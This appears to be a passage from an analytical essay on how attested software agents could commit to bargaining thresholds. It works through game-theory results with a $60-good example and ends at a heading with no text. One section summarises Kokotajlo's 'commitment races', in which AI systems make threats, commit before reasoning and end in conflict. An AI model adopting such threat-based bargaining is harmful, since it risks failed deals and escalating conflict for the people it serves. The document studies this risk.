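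A public register of agents would let the buyer check whether the seller has appointed anyone else, but only if sales through unlisted agents, or by the owner in person, had no legal effect. Land registers in many countries come close to this rule, since a transfer of ownership is not complete until the register records it. The registry in the *Device-Native* design could not provide this check, because it lists code and the seller could run a second, unlisted program. For a used bicycle, administering a register of agents would probably cost more than the extra profit. The seller would also have to disclose her agent publicly, and perhaps its threshold, so she could not quietly try a lower price with a different buyer.

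Large sellers may need fewer safeguards against going around their own agents because they have a reputation to lose. Cai and Cont describe American car dealers who paid salesmen a commission, usually 25–30% of the profit over the manufacturer's invoice price. Rebates and other payments from the manufacturer lowered the dealer's real cost below the invoice price. A salesman therefore had no reason to sell below invoice, even when the dealer would still have made money. A customer could ask for the owner, but Cai and Cont suggest that an owner who uses the same contract for many sales can credibly refuse to change it for one.

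The size of the effect depends on how many other buyers would find out. Suppose a firm with a $95 threshold sells one unit for $80 after a customer walks away, and gains $20 on that sale. If 100 later customers hear of it and also pay $80 instead of $95, the firm loses $1,500. Schelling points out that a pledge of reputation works only if others can observe both the original position and the final price, so a firm that bargains in private would have to publish its prices or let someone audit them. A person selling a single used good has no later sales to put at risk.

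## How a visible threshold changes the price, and where to set it

Suppose the seller has transferred the good to her agent's key, so that it can be sold only through the agent. The buyer has checked the code, and he knows this and that the agent refuses any offer below $95. Suppose also, for now, that both sides know the good is worth $60 to her and $100 to him.

### What a self-interested buyer does at $95

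Economists would predict the price by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then what people will do earlier if they foresee it. The agent decides last, and its code already fixes its answer to every offer. It will reject $94 and accept $95 for a good worth $100, so a buyer who cares only about his own gain will pay $95 and gain $5. (Many people turn down very unequal terms even at a cost to themselves, as later experiments show.) The seller can foresee this when she sets the threshold, and a purely self-interested buyer would also pay $99.

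Her gain depends on the price she would have got without the rule. Earlier examples assumed $80, and there is some evidence that AI agents settle near the middle. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle over an item when neither knew the other's limit. The average price was close to the midpoint between the two limits, with a deviation of about 8.7% of the surplus, or $3.50 when the surplus is $40. Newer models may bargain differently. If $80 is roughly right, the threshold moves $15 from the buyer to the seller.

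Miettinen and Perea (2010), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, show that a visible commitment can completely reverse the outcome. One side proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. Without commitments, the proposer keeps almost everything, because the responder prefers a little to nothing. Miettinen and Perea then let each side first commit, visibly and at a small cost, to refuse anything below a minimum share it chooses. The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, because he does best by offering exactly whatever minimum the responder has set and keeping the rest. So the responder sets a minimum that leaves the proposer only what he would get without a deal. If the buyer of the $60 good makes the only offer, he pays about $60 to an uncommitted seller and about $100 to a committed one.

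This result depends on the commitment lasting. Miettinen and Perea also study longer negotiations in which the two sides take turns proposing and every commitment lapses at the end of the round. If a gain keeps a fraction δ of its value when a round passes, the responder's share approaches 1/(1 + δ) as the number of rounds grows and the cost of committing approaches zero. For δ = 0.9, that is about $21 of the $40. She would have got about $19 without any commitments, so a commitment she has to renew every round adds only about $2 to her share.

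### A threshold that the buyer cannot see

A buyer who can't see the rule has to guess, like the proposer who faces an agent with a secret contract. Suppose he can make one final offer, of either $80 or $95. Offering $95 certainly gains him $5, while offering $80 gains him $20, but only if the agent has no $95 minimum. He offers $80 unless he thinks such a minimum is more than 75% likely.

His guess is the same whether or not she has loaded the rule. If he offers $95, she gets $95 either way. If he offers $80, she gains $20 without the rule and nothing with it. A hidden threshold never helps her in this exchange and sometimes loses her the sale.

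### The buyer's alternative sets the limit

Now suppose another shop sells an identical good for $88. The buyer can gain $12 there, so he will not pay the seller's agent $95 for a gain of $5. The shop has lowered his reservation price from $100 to $88, and no threshold above $88 will produce a sale. In general, if the buyer can gain *b* elsewhere, the highest threshold he will meet is 100 − *b*.

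The same shop might have made no difference in ordinary haggling. Miettinen and Perea cite a 1989 result by Ken Binmore and colleagues that an outside option has no effect if it is worth less to a party than the deal he would reach anyway. A buyer who expects to pay $80 gains $20, so his threat to leave for a gain of $12 would not be credible. But a committed seller has to leave him at least that $12. Buyers who face many such agents therefore have more reason to look for alternatives, even ones they would never have used before.

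A seller who sets her threshold without knowing about the shop sells nothing. If she thinks the buyer is equally likely to have the $88 alternative or none, a threshold of $95 gains her $35 half of the time, or $17.50 on average, while a threshold of $88 gains her $28 every time.

### Holding out without proof

A seller with no enclave can still refuse offer after offer and hope the buyer comes to believe she won't accept less. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this kind of bargaining. Each side has some probability *z* of being inflexible, which means it demands a fixed share, accepts anything at least as good and refuses everything else forever. A flexible party can behave the same way for as long as it likes, and the other side can't tell the difference.

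Once the two sides have made incompatible demands, each waits for the other to give way. Abreu and Gul prove that when both can make offers frequently, a flexible party that reveals its flexibility ends up accepting the other's demand. *Bargaining and Reputation*, Levin's (2006) lecture notes on their model, equates revealing flexibility with admitting defeat.

Suppose the seller insists on $95 and the buyer on $80, and each day of delay reduces the value of any eventual gain by about 10%. The buyer would gain $5 by giving way now and $20 if the seller gave way. Waiting a day costs him 50 cents, 10% of the $5, for a chance at an extra $15. In equilibrium he must be indifferent between waiting and giving way, so the chance that she gives way that day, her concession rate λ, must be 0.5/15, or about 3.3%. The seller would gain $20 by giving way now, so waiting costs her $2 a day, and the buyer's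 concession rate is 2/15, or about 13.3%.

As flexible sellers give way, a seller who is still holding out looks more and more likely to be inflexible. If they give way at rate λ from the start, the probability that a seller is still holding out after *t* days is e^(−λ*t*). When this has fallen to *z*, only the inflexible remain. Her reputation is then complete, at time

*T* = −ln(*z*)/λ.

If *z* is 5% for both sides, *T* is about 90 days for the seller and 22 for the buyer. But after day 22 she would know that he will never pay more than $80, so she would have no reason to wait. Abreu and Gul show that both reputations must be complete at the same moment, so the side with the longer *T* has to give way at the start with enough probability to make the two times equal. In this example the seller accepts $80 immediately about 89% of the time. A flexible seller who demands $95 expects a gain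 of $20, the same as if she had accepted $80 at once.

The size of her demand is what weakens her. It leaves the buyer so little that he loses almost nothing by waiting.

An attestation that the buyer fully believes raises her *z* to 1. Since ln(1) = 0, her *T* falls to zero, and a flexible buyer concedes at once because he knows she never will. Only the 5% of buyers who are themselves inflexible refuse to pay $95, so she expects 0.95 × $35, or $33.25. The attestation adds $13.25 to the value of the same demand.

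The proof doesn't have to be perfect. If the buyer is, for instance, 90% sure that she hasn't kept some way around her agent, her *T* is about three days and he gives way at once with a probability of about 92%. The two sides are equally strong when her *z* is about 47%. Below that, she has to give way at the start instead.

Proof matters less if the buyer cannot pretend to be inflexible. Abreu and Gul build on Myerson's earlier result that when only one side may be inflexible and offers are frequent, the other side meets the inflexible demand without delay, however small the probability that it is genuine. In the formula, the buyer's *z* is then zero and his *T* is infinite. A seller facing a purchasing program known to give way eventually could therefore hold out for $95 without an enclave, if the program reasoned as the theory assumes. Her attestation helps her most against a buyer who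 can also hold out convincingly. If the buyer has a good alternative, her reputation for stubbornness may have no effect, since Miettinen and Perea note a finding by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that outside options can remove that effect altogether.

The model has some experimental support. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) introduced inflexible bargainers into a laboratory version of it, and the other participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

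Negotiators also make claims of firmness that hardly anyone believes. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, gives the example of Greece's 2015 debt talks. In May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour. In July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that broke almost all of his red lines. Tatur models announcements that bind the speaker only with a small, unobservable probability and finds that they still influence the final compromise. If the seller is three times as likely as the buyer to be bound, and they are otherwise alike and risk-neutral, his formula gives her three quarters of the surplus, a price of about $90. In the waiting model, a difference like this hardly matters when both probabilities are tiny, because they affect the price only through their logarithms. The two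 models differ on how much a slightly more believable bluff is worth, but in both the seller gets less than she would if she could fully prove her commitment.

### Choosing a threshold when the buyer's value is unknown

Until now the seller has known that the good is worth $100 to the buyer. Usually she has only a rough idea. Write *c* for what the good is worth to her and *F*(*r*) for the probability that the buyer values it at less than *r*. If she sets a threshold of *r*, she sells with probability 1 − *F*(*r*) and gains *r* − *c* when she does. She should choose *r* to maximise

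(*r* − *c*)(1 − *F*(*r*)).

With a higher threshold, the seller earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. Suppose *c* is $60 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $140, so that the average is $100, as in the original example. The probability of a sale is (140 − *r*)/80, so her expected gain is (*r* − 60)(140 − *r*)/80. This is highest at a threshold of $100, halfway between $60 and $140.

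| Threshold | Chance of a sale | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 75% | $15.00 | $22.50 | $2.50 |
| $95 | 56% | $19.69 | $12.66 | $7.66 |
| $100 | 50% | $20.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $105 | 44% | $19.69 | $7.66 | $12.66 |
| $120 | 25% | $15.00 | $2.50 | $22.50 |

At $100 she turns away half of the buyers, although nearly all of them value the good more than she does. The other half gain $20 each on average, so the buyer's expected gain is $10. The remaining $10 of the average $40 surplus is lost in impasses.

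If the two sides always split the difference between $60 and the buyer's true value, each would expect $20. Compared with that, the threshold gains the seller nothing and costs the buyer $10. But to split the difference, both sides must know the buyer's value, agree to share the gain equally and never fail to close, whereas the seller with the threshold knows only the range of possible values and has to set one figure for every buyer. If she could see each buyer's value and set a threshold to match, she would take nearly all of the $40 expected gain. If she can't see it, she may not get an even split either, because a buyer with a value of $140, who should pay $100, can claim that his value is $90 and pay $75.

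The calculation also assumes that she faces one buyer, that he has no outside option, that both care only about their average gain and that she has estimated the range correctly. If every buyer could instead go to the shop that charges $88, her best threshold would be $88. She would sell 65% of the time, and her expected gain would be $18.20.

Better information about the buyer makes the threshold much more valuable. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value is between $90 and $110. Her best threshold is $90, which the buyer will pay whatever his exact value. She expects $30, the buyer expects $10 and no surplus is lost. Splitting the difference would have given her only $20 on average, because the buyer's average value is still $100.

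The table also suggests that she should err on the low side. Thresholds of $95 and $105 each cost her 31 cents compared with the best one, but at $95 she sells more often and the buyer's expected gain is $5 higher. If she cares at all about repeat business or about the buyer, it is better to set the threshold too low than too high.

### Why a firm price beats planned haggling

In a broad class of cases, a seller who meets buyers one at a time, and can convey her commitment to each of them, should quote one price and refuse to move. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983) prove in *Optimal Selling Strategies* that this is better for her than committing to a more elaborate plan, such as setting a high price that eager buyers will pay and later offering a discount to buyers who refuse it.

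Suppose she asks for $105 and has committed to toss a coin if the buyer refuses. On heads she offers the good at $95, and on tails she sends him away. A buyer with a value of $112 gains $7 by accepting $105. Refusing gives him an even chance of gaining $17, worth $8.50 on average, so he refuses. Only buyers with values of $115 or more accept the first price. She expects $18.44 from this plan, compared with $20 from a firm $100. The discount wins back some buyers who would never have paid $105, but it also leads others to refuse $105 in the hope of paying less.

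The general proof covers every possible plan at once. Whatever the seller does, a buyer with value *v* ends up with some probability *H*(*v*) of getting the good. Riley and Zeckhauser show that *H* cannot fall as *v* rises, because a buyer can always act as if his value were different. They also show that her expected profit from trying to sell to him depends on *H* only through a weighted average, in which the weight on a buyer of value *v* is

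*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*) − *w*,

multiplied by *f*(*v*), the density of buyers at that value. Here *w* is what the good is worth to her if he doesn't get it. Probabilities between 0 and 1 gain her nothing in such an average. She should never sell where the weights count against her and always sell where they count in her favour, as far as a rising *H* allows. The result is an *H* that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single value, which is the same as a fixed price.

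When values are spread evenly between $60 and $140 and *w* is $60, the first part of the weight is 2*v* − 200. This is negative when *v* is below $100 and positive when it is above, so the price is $100, as before.

The formula also applies when more buyers are coming. If a second buyer will follow at no cost to the seller, the good is worth $80 to her after the first one refuses: the original $60 plus the $20 she can expect to gain from the second. The weight becomes 2*v* − 220, so she should set a threshold of $110 for the first buyer and $100 for the second, which brings her total expected gain to $31.25. If there were endless buyers and each cost her 80 cents to find, the threshold would rise to $132. An acceptance rule can include a different threshold for each buyer, but the agent must then be able to tell buyers apart, or the first one will return under another name to get the lower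 threshold.

Riley and Zeckhauser find that calling back earlier buyers can help when there are few of them. In one example, two buyers each value the good at ½, ¾ or 1, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Without callbacks, the best plan is to ask ¾ of the first buyer and ½ of the second, for an expected profit of 44/64. The seller can raise this to 47/64 by asking ⅞ of the first buyer, then ¾ of the second, and, if both refuse, offering the good to the first at ½. A first buyer with a value of 1 pays ⅞ immediately because he has only a one in four chance of getting the later offer. The seller has to commit to this plan too. If she could skip the second buyer and come straight back, the first would wait.

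The case for one firm price also weakens when buyers dislike risk. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest that the seller could then ask for bids and accept higher bids with higher probability. A very cautious buyer would bid almost his full value rather than risk losing the good. *Possibly Final Offers* examines a related tactic, in which the seller announces a final offer but may revise it. This tactic can beat a fixed price when high-value buyers are risk-averse, but not when buyers are risk-neutral. A seller could build this kind of randomness into an attested rule, but the buyer would have to trust its source.

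For the seller of the $60 good, an attested threshold resembles a price tag in a department store. Riley and Zeckhauser conjecture that large stores with reputations use fixed prices because they are best placed to commit to them, while the owner of an antique shop on a back road has to haggle with a motorist he will never see again. An attestation would let the shop owner commit as the store does, but he could no longer announce a firm price and then relent when a customer is about to leave, which Riley and Zeckhauser consider the ideal tactic for anyone who can get away with it.

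### What she loses if she can cut the price later

Suppose the seller asks $100 but cannot commit to that price. If a buyer refuses, his value is probably below $100, so she will want to ask $80 next, and $70 if he refuses again. But a buyer with a value of $110 can anticipate these cuts. He gains $10 by buying now and $30 by waiting for the first cut, so he waits too, and she can no longer infer from a refusal that the buyer's value is low.

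The economist Ronald Coase raised this problem in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972). A monopolist who sells a durable good competes in effect with her own future prices, because customers can wait. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) sets out the argument. After selling at the monopoly price, the monopolist is tempted to lower it for the remaining customers, and to keep lowering it until it reaches her cost. Customers foresee this and won't pay more at the start, so she has to begin near her cost. Each price lasts only until the next change, so the price collapses, in Coase's phrase, "in the twinkling of an eye." This claim is known as the Coase conjecture.

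The same reasoning applies to one seller and one buyer whose value she doesn't know. As Abreu and Gul state it, if every value the buyer might have is above the seller's own and offers follow each other quickly, the two agree almost immediately on a price equal to the lowest of those values.

A calculation for the $60 good shows how quickly the loss grows. Suppose she makes all the offers, values again run from $60 to $140, and δ is the fraction of a gain's value that survives until her next offer. In the simplest equilibrium, where her price always depends in the same way on the range of values still possible, her opening price is

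60 + 80*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − δ).

Her expected gain is half of the amount by which this price exceeds $60. If she can never make a second offer, δ is 0, she opens at $100 and she expects $20. If each round of delay costs 10%, she opens at about $79 and expects $9.61. At 1% a round she opens at $67 and expects $3.64, and at 0.1% she expects $1.23. (When the lowest possible value equals the seller's own, as it does here, the game also has more complicated equilibria, and in some of them she does better.)

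Software makes this problem worse. If a shopkeeper changes his prices once a week, he and his customers both lose something by waiting for the next cut. An agent that can make a new offer every second loses almost nothing by waiting, so a buyer who knows this has almost no reason to accept the current price. Unless a seller can bind her agent, its speed may lead it to sell for less than she would have in person.

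The value of a commitment not to cut the price also depends on how much buyers' values differ. If values range from $60 to $140, the commitment raises the seller's expected gain from nearly nothing to $20. If they range from $80 to $120, she can gain about $20 without a commitment, because every buyer will pay about $80, and committing to her best threshold of $90 raises her average gain only to $22.50. If they range from $90 to $110, her best threshold is $90, the same price she would reach without a commitment. These figures assume that the buyer never makes an offer of his own. If he can, he may push the price below $90, and she would need the threshold to prevent that.

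A seller may not need a permanent rule to escape Coase's problem. In *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023) study a seller whose contract can specify what happens over many periods, but who decides each period whether to keep or replace it. The buyer's private value is either high or low. In Coase's argument, the seller's payoff would fall towards the low value as price changes became more frequent. Brzustowski and colleagues prove that with these contracts it stays above the low value by a margin that does not vanish, however frequent the changes become. A program she can replace can therefore still be worth something to her, even though it does not bind her as an irrevocable threshold would.

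## Whether the first side to commit wins

So far only the seller has been able to commit. But the buyer can also load a rule into an enclave, such as a rule against paying more than $65. If the seller's rule is to accept no less than $95, the two agents will never agree, so it seems to matter a great deal who commits first.

Schelling first imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the two sides know each other's reservation prices, each should try to make the first firm offer. A seller who says "$95, cross my heart" leaves the buyer to choose between a gain of $5 and nothing. If the buyer first says "$65, cross my heart", the seller faces the same choice.

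The first side to commit sets the price here because both sides can commit and each hears the other immediately. Schelling then relaxes both assumptions. If only some people belong to the cult that honours the words, and everyone knows who they are, members have the advantage over outsiders. Likewise, a seller with an enclave need not hurry if the buyer cannot bind himself. If the two sides bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed, their letters can cross in the post. The seller is then bound to $95 and the buyer to $65, so there is no sale.

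### Three ways of being first

Suppose the seller loads her $95 rule at 9:00, the buyer loads his $65 rule at 9:05, and her proof reaches him at 9:10. She committed first but gains nothing by it, because his agent will not pay more than $65, whatever he learns at 9:10.

If he is still uncommitted at 9:10, his best choice is to pay $95. So she benefits from getting her proof of commitment to him before his reaches her, provided he sees it before he commits. If he had committed at 8:55 and his proof was slow to arrive, hers could reach him before his reached her and still be too late.

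Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Two drivers heading for a collision may lose the power to prevent it at different times. If one speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other sees this, the other has to give way. A commitment likewise leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a bad outcome.

The seller can also gain by being the first to become unable to learn what the other side has done. Suppose the buyer knows that she has turned off her incoming messages until noon and will load her $95 rule at 11:00. He could commit to $65 at 10:00, but she would not hear about it and would load her rule anyway, so there would be no sale. He does better to stay uncommitted and pay $95. She wins even though he could have committed first, because his commitment could not have influenced hers.

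This depends on the buyer knowing that she is unreachable. If he doesn't, he may commit at 10:00, hoping she will give way, and then nobody gains. She must also stop listening before he commits. As Schelling points out, being out of town does not help once the messenger is carrying a threat the sender cannot withdraw. If the buyer bound himself to $65 at 8:00, being unreachable only keeps her from learning that $65 is the best she can get.

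An attested program that ignores messages is not enough, because the seller could still read the buyer's proof on her phone and load a different program. She would have to give up control before the buyer could reach her, for example by giving the agent's key to a program that nobody can replace before noon.

### The race to commit before thinking

If the side that commits first wins, both sides will want to commit as soon as possible. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this could go wrong among advanced AI systems. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. He calls these agents "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect them to work, and "cowards" because they usually give in to credible threats.

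In his account, "first" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it knows of when it chooses, whether it learned of them from messages or by reasoning. A buyer who works out that the seller is bound to demand $95 is in the same position as one who has received her proof. He therefore has a reason to commit before he thinks about her at all. This extends Schelling's tactic of being unreachable, since the buyer would be avoiding his own thoughts about the seller as well as her messages.

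Commitments made with less thought are usually worse. A seller who rushes may set a threshold that the buyer cannot meet. Both sides would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by going early. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. Both formulas give $80 for the $60 good if the two sides care only about average gains, but in other cases they differ. When the systems meet years later, they end up at war.

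Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and says he isn't certain the problem is big. He accepts that in most ordinary dealings the stakes are low enough for reputation to restrain people, since giving in to one bully attracts others. But he expects reputation to restrain AI systems less, and he expects them to find commitments easier to make and prove, because a system can alter its code.

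*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, which is that if both sides follow this advice, each commits without knowing what the other has committed to, like the writers of the crossing letters. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from causing a disaster.

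### Refusing to reward an early commitment

The early party gains only if the later one gives in. A buyer who thinks $80 is fair could instead answer a demand for $95 by accepting with a probability just below 4/7. The seller gains $35 if he accepts, so she expects slightly less than $20, which is what she would have gained at $80. At any price *p* above $80, he can remove her incentive by accepting with a probability just below

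20/(*p* − 60).

At $90 this is two thirds. He punishes a greedy demand just enough to make it unprofitable, and he still buys the good more often than if he refused every price above $80.

The policy works only if the seller takes it into account before she sets her threshold. Once she has irrevocably loaded the $95 rule, refusing three times in seven costs the buyer about $2.14 on average and doesn't change her rule. A buyer who considers only the consequences from then on will pay the $95. The policy benefits him only if he would follow it even at a loss and sellers know this.

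Kokotajlo's definition of a consequentialist excludes such a buyer, so the policy does not refute his argument. The policy does suggest that the race is less dangerous when many people refuse to reward it. People can still honestly disagree about what is fair. A seller who thinks $90 is fair and commits before she learns what the buyer thinks will lose the sale a third of the time. The buyer could prove his policy by attesting to it, but the proof would have to reach her before she committed.

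### Commitments that react to other commitments

Besides setting a price, a rule in software can read the counterpart's program and respond to what that program would do. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a commitment absolute if it is irrevocable and can depend on the other side's commitments.

They illustrate this with the letters that each new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate could deter an attack if the enemy knew about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if they contain an order to retaliate. The prime minister can no longer use the deterrent, because the enemy committed first and made its attack depend on what the letters say.

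Landis and Schwartzbach call a move of this kind a Stackelberg attack, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets with a leader and followers in 1934. The attacker commits to doing something harmful unless the others commit as it wishes. This works only if the attacker prefers some other outcome to the ordinary one and can threaten the victim with something worse than giving in. A game is Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can make such commitments, in any order. Haggling over the $60 good is not resilient, since the price can be $95 or $65 depending on who commits first. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that checking for resilience is computationally intractable in general, although it can be done efficiently for two players who can see each other's moves.

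### Two escrow contracts with the same purpose

Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published designs for escrow on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that can run programs. Both hold the buyer's money until he receives the good. Suppose the good is a digital file worth $100 to the buyer, and the price is $80.

In the first design, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the seller publishes a hash of the file and deposits, say, $10. The buyer deposits $90, which is the $80 price plus $10. The seller then submits a file. If the buyer accepts it, he gets $10 back and the seller gets $90. If he disputes it, the contract checks the file's hash against the published one. If the hashes match, the seller gets $90 and the buyer gets nothing back. If they don't, the buyer recovers his $90. Normally the seller sends the right file and the buyer accepts it, gaining $20.

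Now suppose the seller commits first. Her program will send the wrong file unless the buyer has committed to disputing the right one. If he refuses, there is no trade and he gains nothing. If he complies, he receives a file worth $100 and pays $90 in all, including his lost deposit, so he still gains $10. He therefore commits to making a false complaint.

The seller earns nothing extra from this, because she receives $90 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume she is "weakly malicious", meaning she will harm the buyer if it costs her nothing. In this simplified version, a deposit of $20 or more would prevent the attack. In the full contract, where the parties can also submit garbage, the attack works whatever the size of the deposit.

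The attack also requires a buyer who can commit. The seller sends the file before the buyer decides whether to dispute it, so her program has nothing to react to unless he has bound himself in advance. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the contract is safe when only one side can commit. The buyer here would be better off without the power to bind himself, unlike the people in Schelling's culture, who gained an advantage by belonging to the cult.

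Schwartzbach's own design sends disputes to an outside arbiter, who occasionally makes mistakes. The buyer deposits the price, and the seller delivers the good outside the contract. If the buyer disputes delivery, he adds a further deposit. The seller can then give up, or match his deposit and call the arbiter. The winner gets the price and a deposit. The seller no longer has a reason to provoke a false complaint, because the arbiter might wrongly side with the buyer. Her threat also fails if the deposits meet the design's conditions, because the buyer would rather face a seller who withholds the good and contests his complaint than falsely dispute a good he has received. Whichever side commits first, the seller delivers and the buyer accepts.

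In a blog post on this work, *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, Landis and Schwartzbach admit that they don't fully understand what makes some contracts resilient. They also don't think anyone can carry out such attacks yet. On the Ethereum blockchain, a contract cannot easily inspect another contract, and users must state their fees in advance instead of making them depend on what others do. However, a program could check whether the other side's code had a particular hash without analyzing the code itself. Attested agents can already exchange such hashes, so inspecting code may be less of an obstacle for them than for contracts on a blockchain.

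### What each side does before the bargaining starts

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) treats commitment as a process instead of a single move. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. A program can take information about the other program as an input, so it doesn't have to contain a fixed demand. The model divides their dealings at a time *T*, when both first know which program the other has committed to. DiGiovanni later clarified that *T* depends on when the agents choose and verify their programs, and need not be an outside deadline.

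Before *T*, each agent can make three kinds of move at any time:

- It can commit, either to a complete program or to a partial constraint, such as never accepting less than half.
- It can open or close an information channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking about strategy or developing a better way to prove its commitments.

After *T*, the programs report their demands and what each side will do if they fail to agree.

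DiGiovanni gives a reason other than greed for closing a channel. Suppose the seller wants to use a careful program that would offer most buyers $80, but she can't prove until Friday that she is using it. The buyer might commit on Wednesday to paying at most $65, but only if he expected this to influence her. She can show him that it won't by refusing to receive messages until Friday, but the risk is that he does the same.

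In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why a buyer might choose not to look at the seller's program even when looking is free. Her program could set a higher price for a buyer who looked before choosing his own program, since he probably looked in order to adapt to her demands. Suppose he thinks the price may be $95 for buyers who looked and $80 for those who didn't. If he looks, he pays $95 and gains $5. If he commits without looking to pay at most $80, he gains $20 if her program has this clause, but nothing if it charges everyone $95. He should commit without looking if he thinks the clause is more than 25% likely. If he does and her program charges everyone $95, the two sides fail to agree, even though both can prove their commitments perfectly.

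Attestation makes this problem worse because the buyer asks for it by sending a challenge, so the seller knows he is looking. She could even wait for his challenge before loading the $95 rule. DiGiovanni mentions a similar tactic, where Alice watches for Bob to check her program, then locks in a high demand. The seller could publish an attestation for anyone to download anonymously, but without a fresh challenge it might be out of date.

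The model is a framework, not a prediction of who will win. It assumes fully credible commitments, no private information and only two agents. DiGiovanni is also wary of explaining behaviour by saying that someone wants to "move first". The phrase is useful shorthand but does not explain why a party would expect to do worse by learning something about the other side. In the last example, the buyer avoids looking because he expects her program to charge him $15 more if he does.

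### What limits the advantage

A marketplace could try to settle conflicts by making the later commitment give way to the earlier one. A timestamp would then decide whether the price was $95 or $65, and both sides would have a reason to falsify theirs. An owner who controls the enclave's clock could set it back. A blockchain gives everyone the same record, but whoever assembles a block of transactions normally chooses their order and could sell the first position. Without a priority rule, two rigid agents remain deadlocked even if everyone agrees which of them committed first.

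Other buyers and sellers can also weaken the advantage. A seller who ignores all messages until noon may miss a better offer, and a buyer with a good alternative can leave. However, competition does not always protect the buyer. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) model at least two vendors and a buyer who loses something by waiting. They find that the first vendor to commit can sell at the buyer's full value by making its strategy depend on the others' commitments. Their blog post describes how this works for miners, who assemble the blocks. The next miner in line threatens to offer cheap space unless the later miners commit to excluding certain customers. Those customers can then buy only from the miner who made the threat.

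Buyers can use the same method against a seller, as Landis and Schwartzbach show for auctions of space in a block. To adapt their example, suppose a seller auctions two identical goods with a minimum price of $60 each, and three buyers value them at $70, $75 and $100. Normally the two highest bidders each pay just over $70. Suppose the $100 buyer instead commits to bidding slightly over $60 if the other two commit to bidding $60, and to making his usual bid otherwise. If they accept, he is sure to get one good, and they have an even chance of getting the second. The $75 buyer gives up a certain gain of about $5 for an even chance of gaining $15, and the $70 buyer gets an even chance of gaining $10 instead of nothing. Both accept, and the seller loses almost all her profit. If the middle buyer valued the good at $90, he would refuse, because he would give up a certain $20 for an average of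 $15.

A platform could remove the reward for speed by accepting sealed thresholds until noon and opening them together. But at 9:00 the seller could still show the buyer an attested program that will submit $95 at noon, which would again leave the buyer with the last clear chance to avoid a failed deal. To prevent this, the platform could let each side secretly replace its threshold until the deadline, so that neither could prove beforehand what it would submit. Schelling notes that the mandatory secret ballot protects voters from threats. It works in much the same way, because voters cannot prove how they voted. Under the platform's rule, each side would have to choose its threshold without knowing the other's, so the seller could still submit $95 and the buyer $65, and there would be no deal.

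## What happens when both sides commit

Suppose the seller and the buyer each decide overnight whether to load a rule, and neither can see the other's choice until morning. The seller's rule would bar her from accepting less than $95, and the buyer's would bar him from paying more than $65. Neither side goes first, so the order of moves can't determine the price.

### Two rules and one good

If neither side loads a rule, they haggle and settle at $80. Their gains are then:

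| | Buyer stays flexible | Buyer commits to at most $65 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays flexible** | $20 each | Seller $5, buyer $35 |
| **Seller commits to at least $95** | Seller $35, buyer $5 | Nothing for either |

If the seller is sure that the buyer will commit, she should stay flexible and take the $5. If she is sure that he won't, she should commit and gain $35 instead of $20. The buyer's position is the same, so in one equilibrium only the seller commits, and in another only the buyer does. Both equilibria split the $40 unevenly, but neither wastes any of it. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. The two sides can't work out from the table which of them should stay flexible, and if each expects the other to, they both commit and there is no sale.

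In a further equilibrium, each side is unsure what the other will do. Write *x* for the probability that the buyer commits. The seller expects 35(1 − *x*) if she commits and 5*x* + 20(1 − *x*) if she stays flexible. She is willing to do either only if these are equal:

35 − 35*x* = 20 − 15*x*, which means *x* = 0.75.

The same calculation applies to the buyer, so each side commits three quarters of the time, and both commit about 56% of the time (0.75²). Each expects $8.75 (0.25 × $35), less than half the $20 each would get if neither could commit.

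Fewer sales would fail with milder thresholds. If each side's rule would secure it a gain of *d* dollars, each side commits with probability *x* = (*d* − 20)/20. With thresholds of $90 and $70, each side commits half the time and a quarter of sales fail. With $82 and $78, only 1% fail. The number of failed sales therefore depends heavily on whether the two sides would choose mild thresholds.

### Why thresholds do not stay mild

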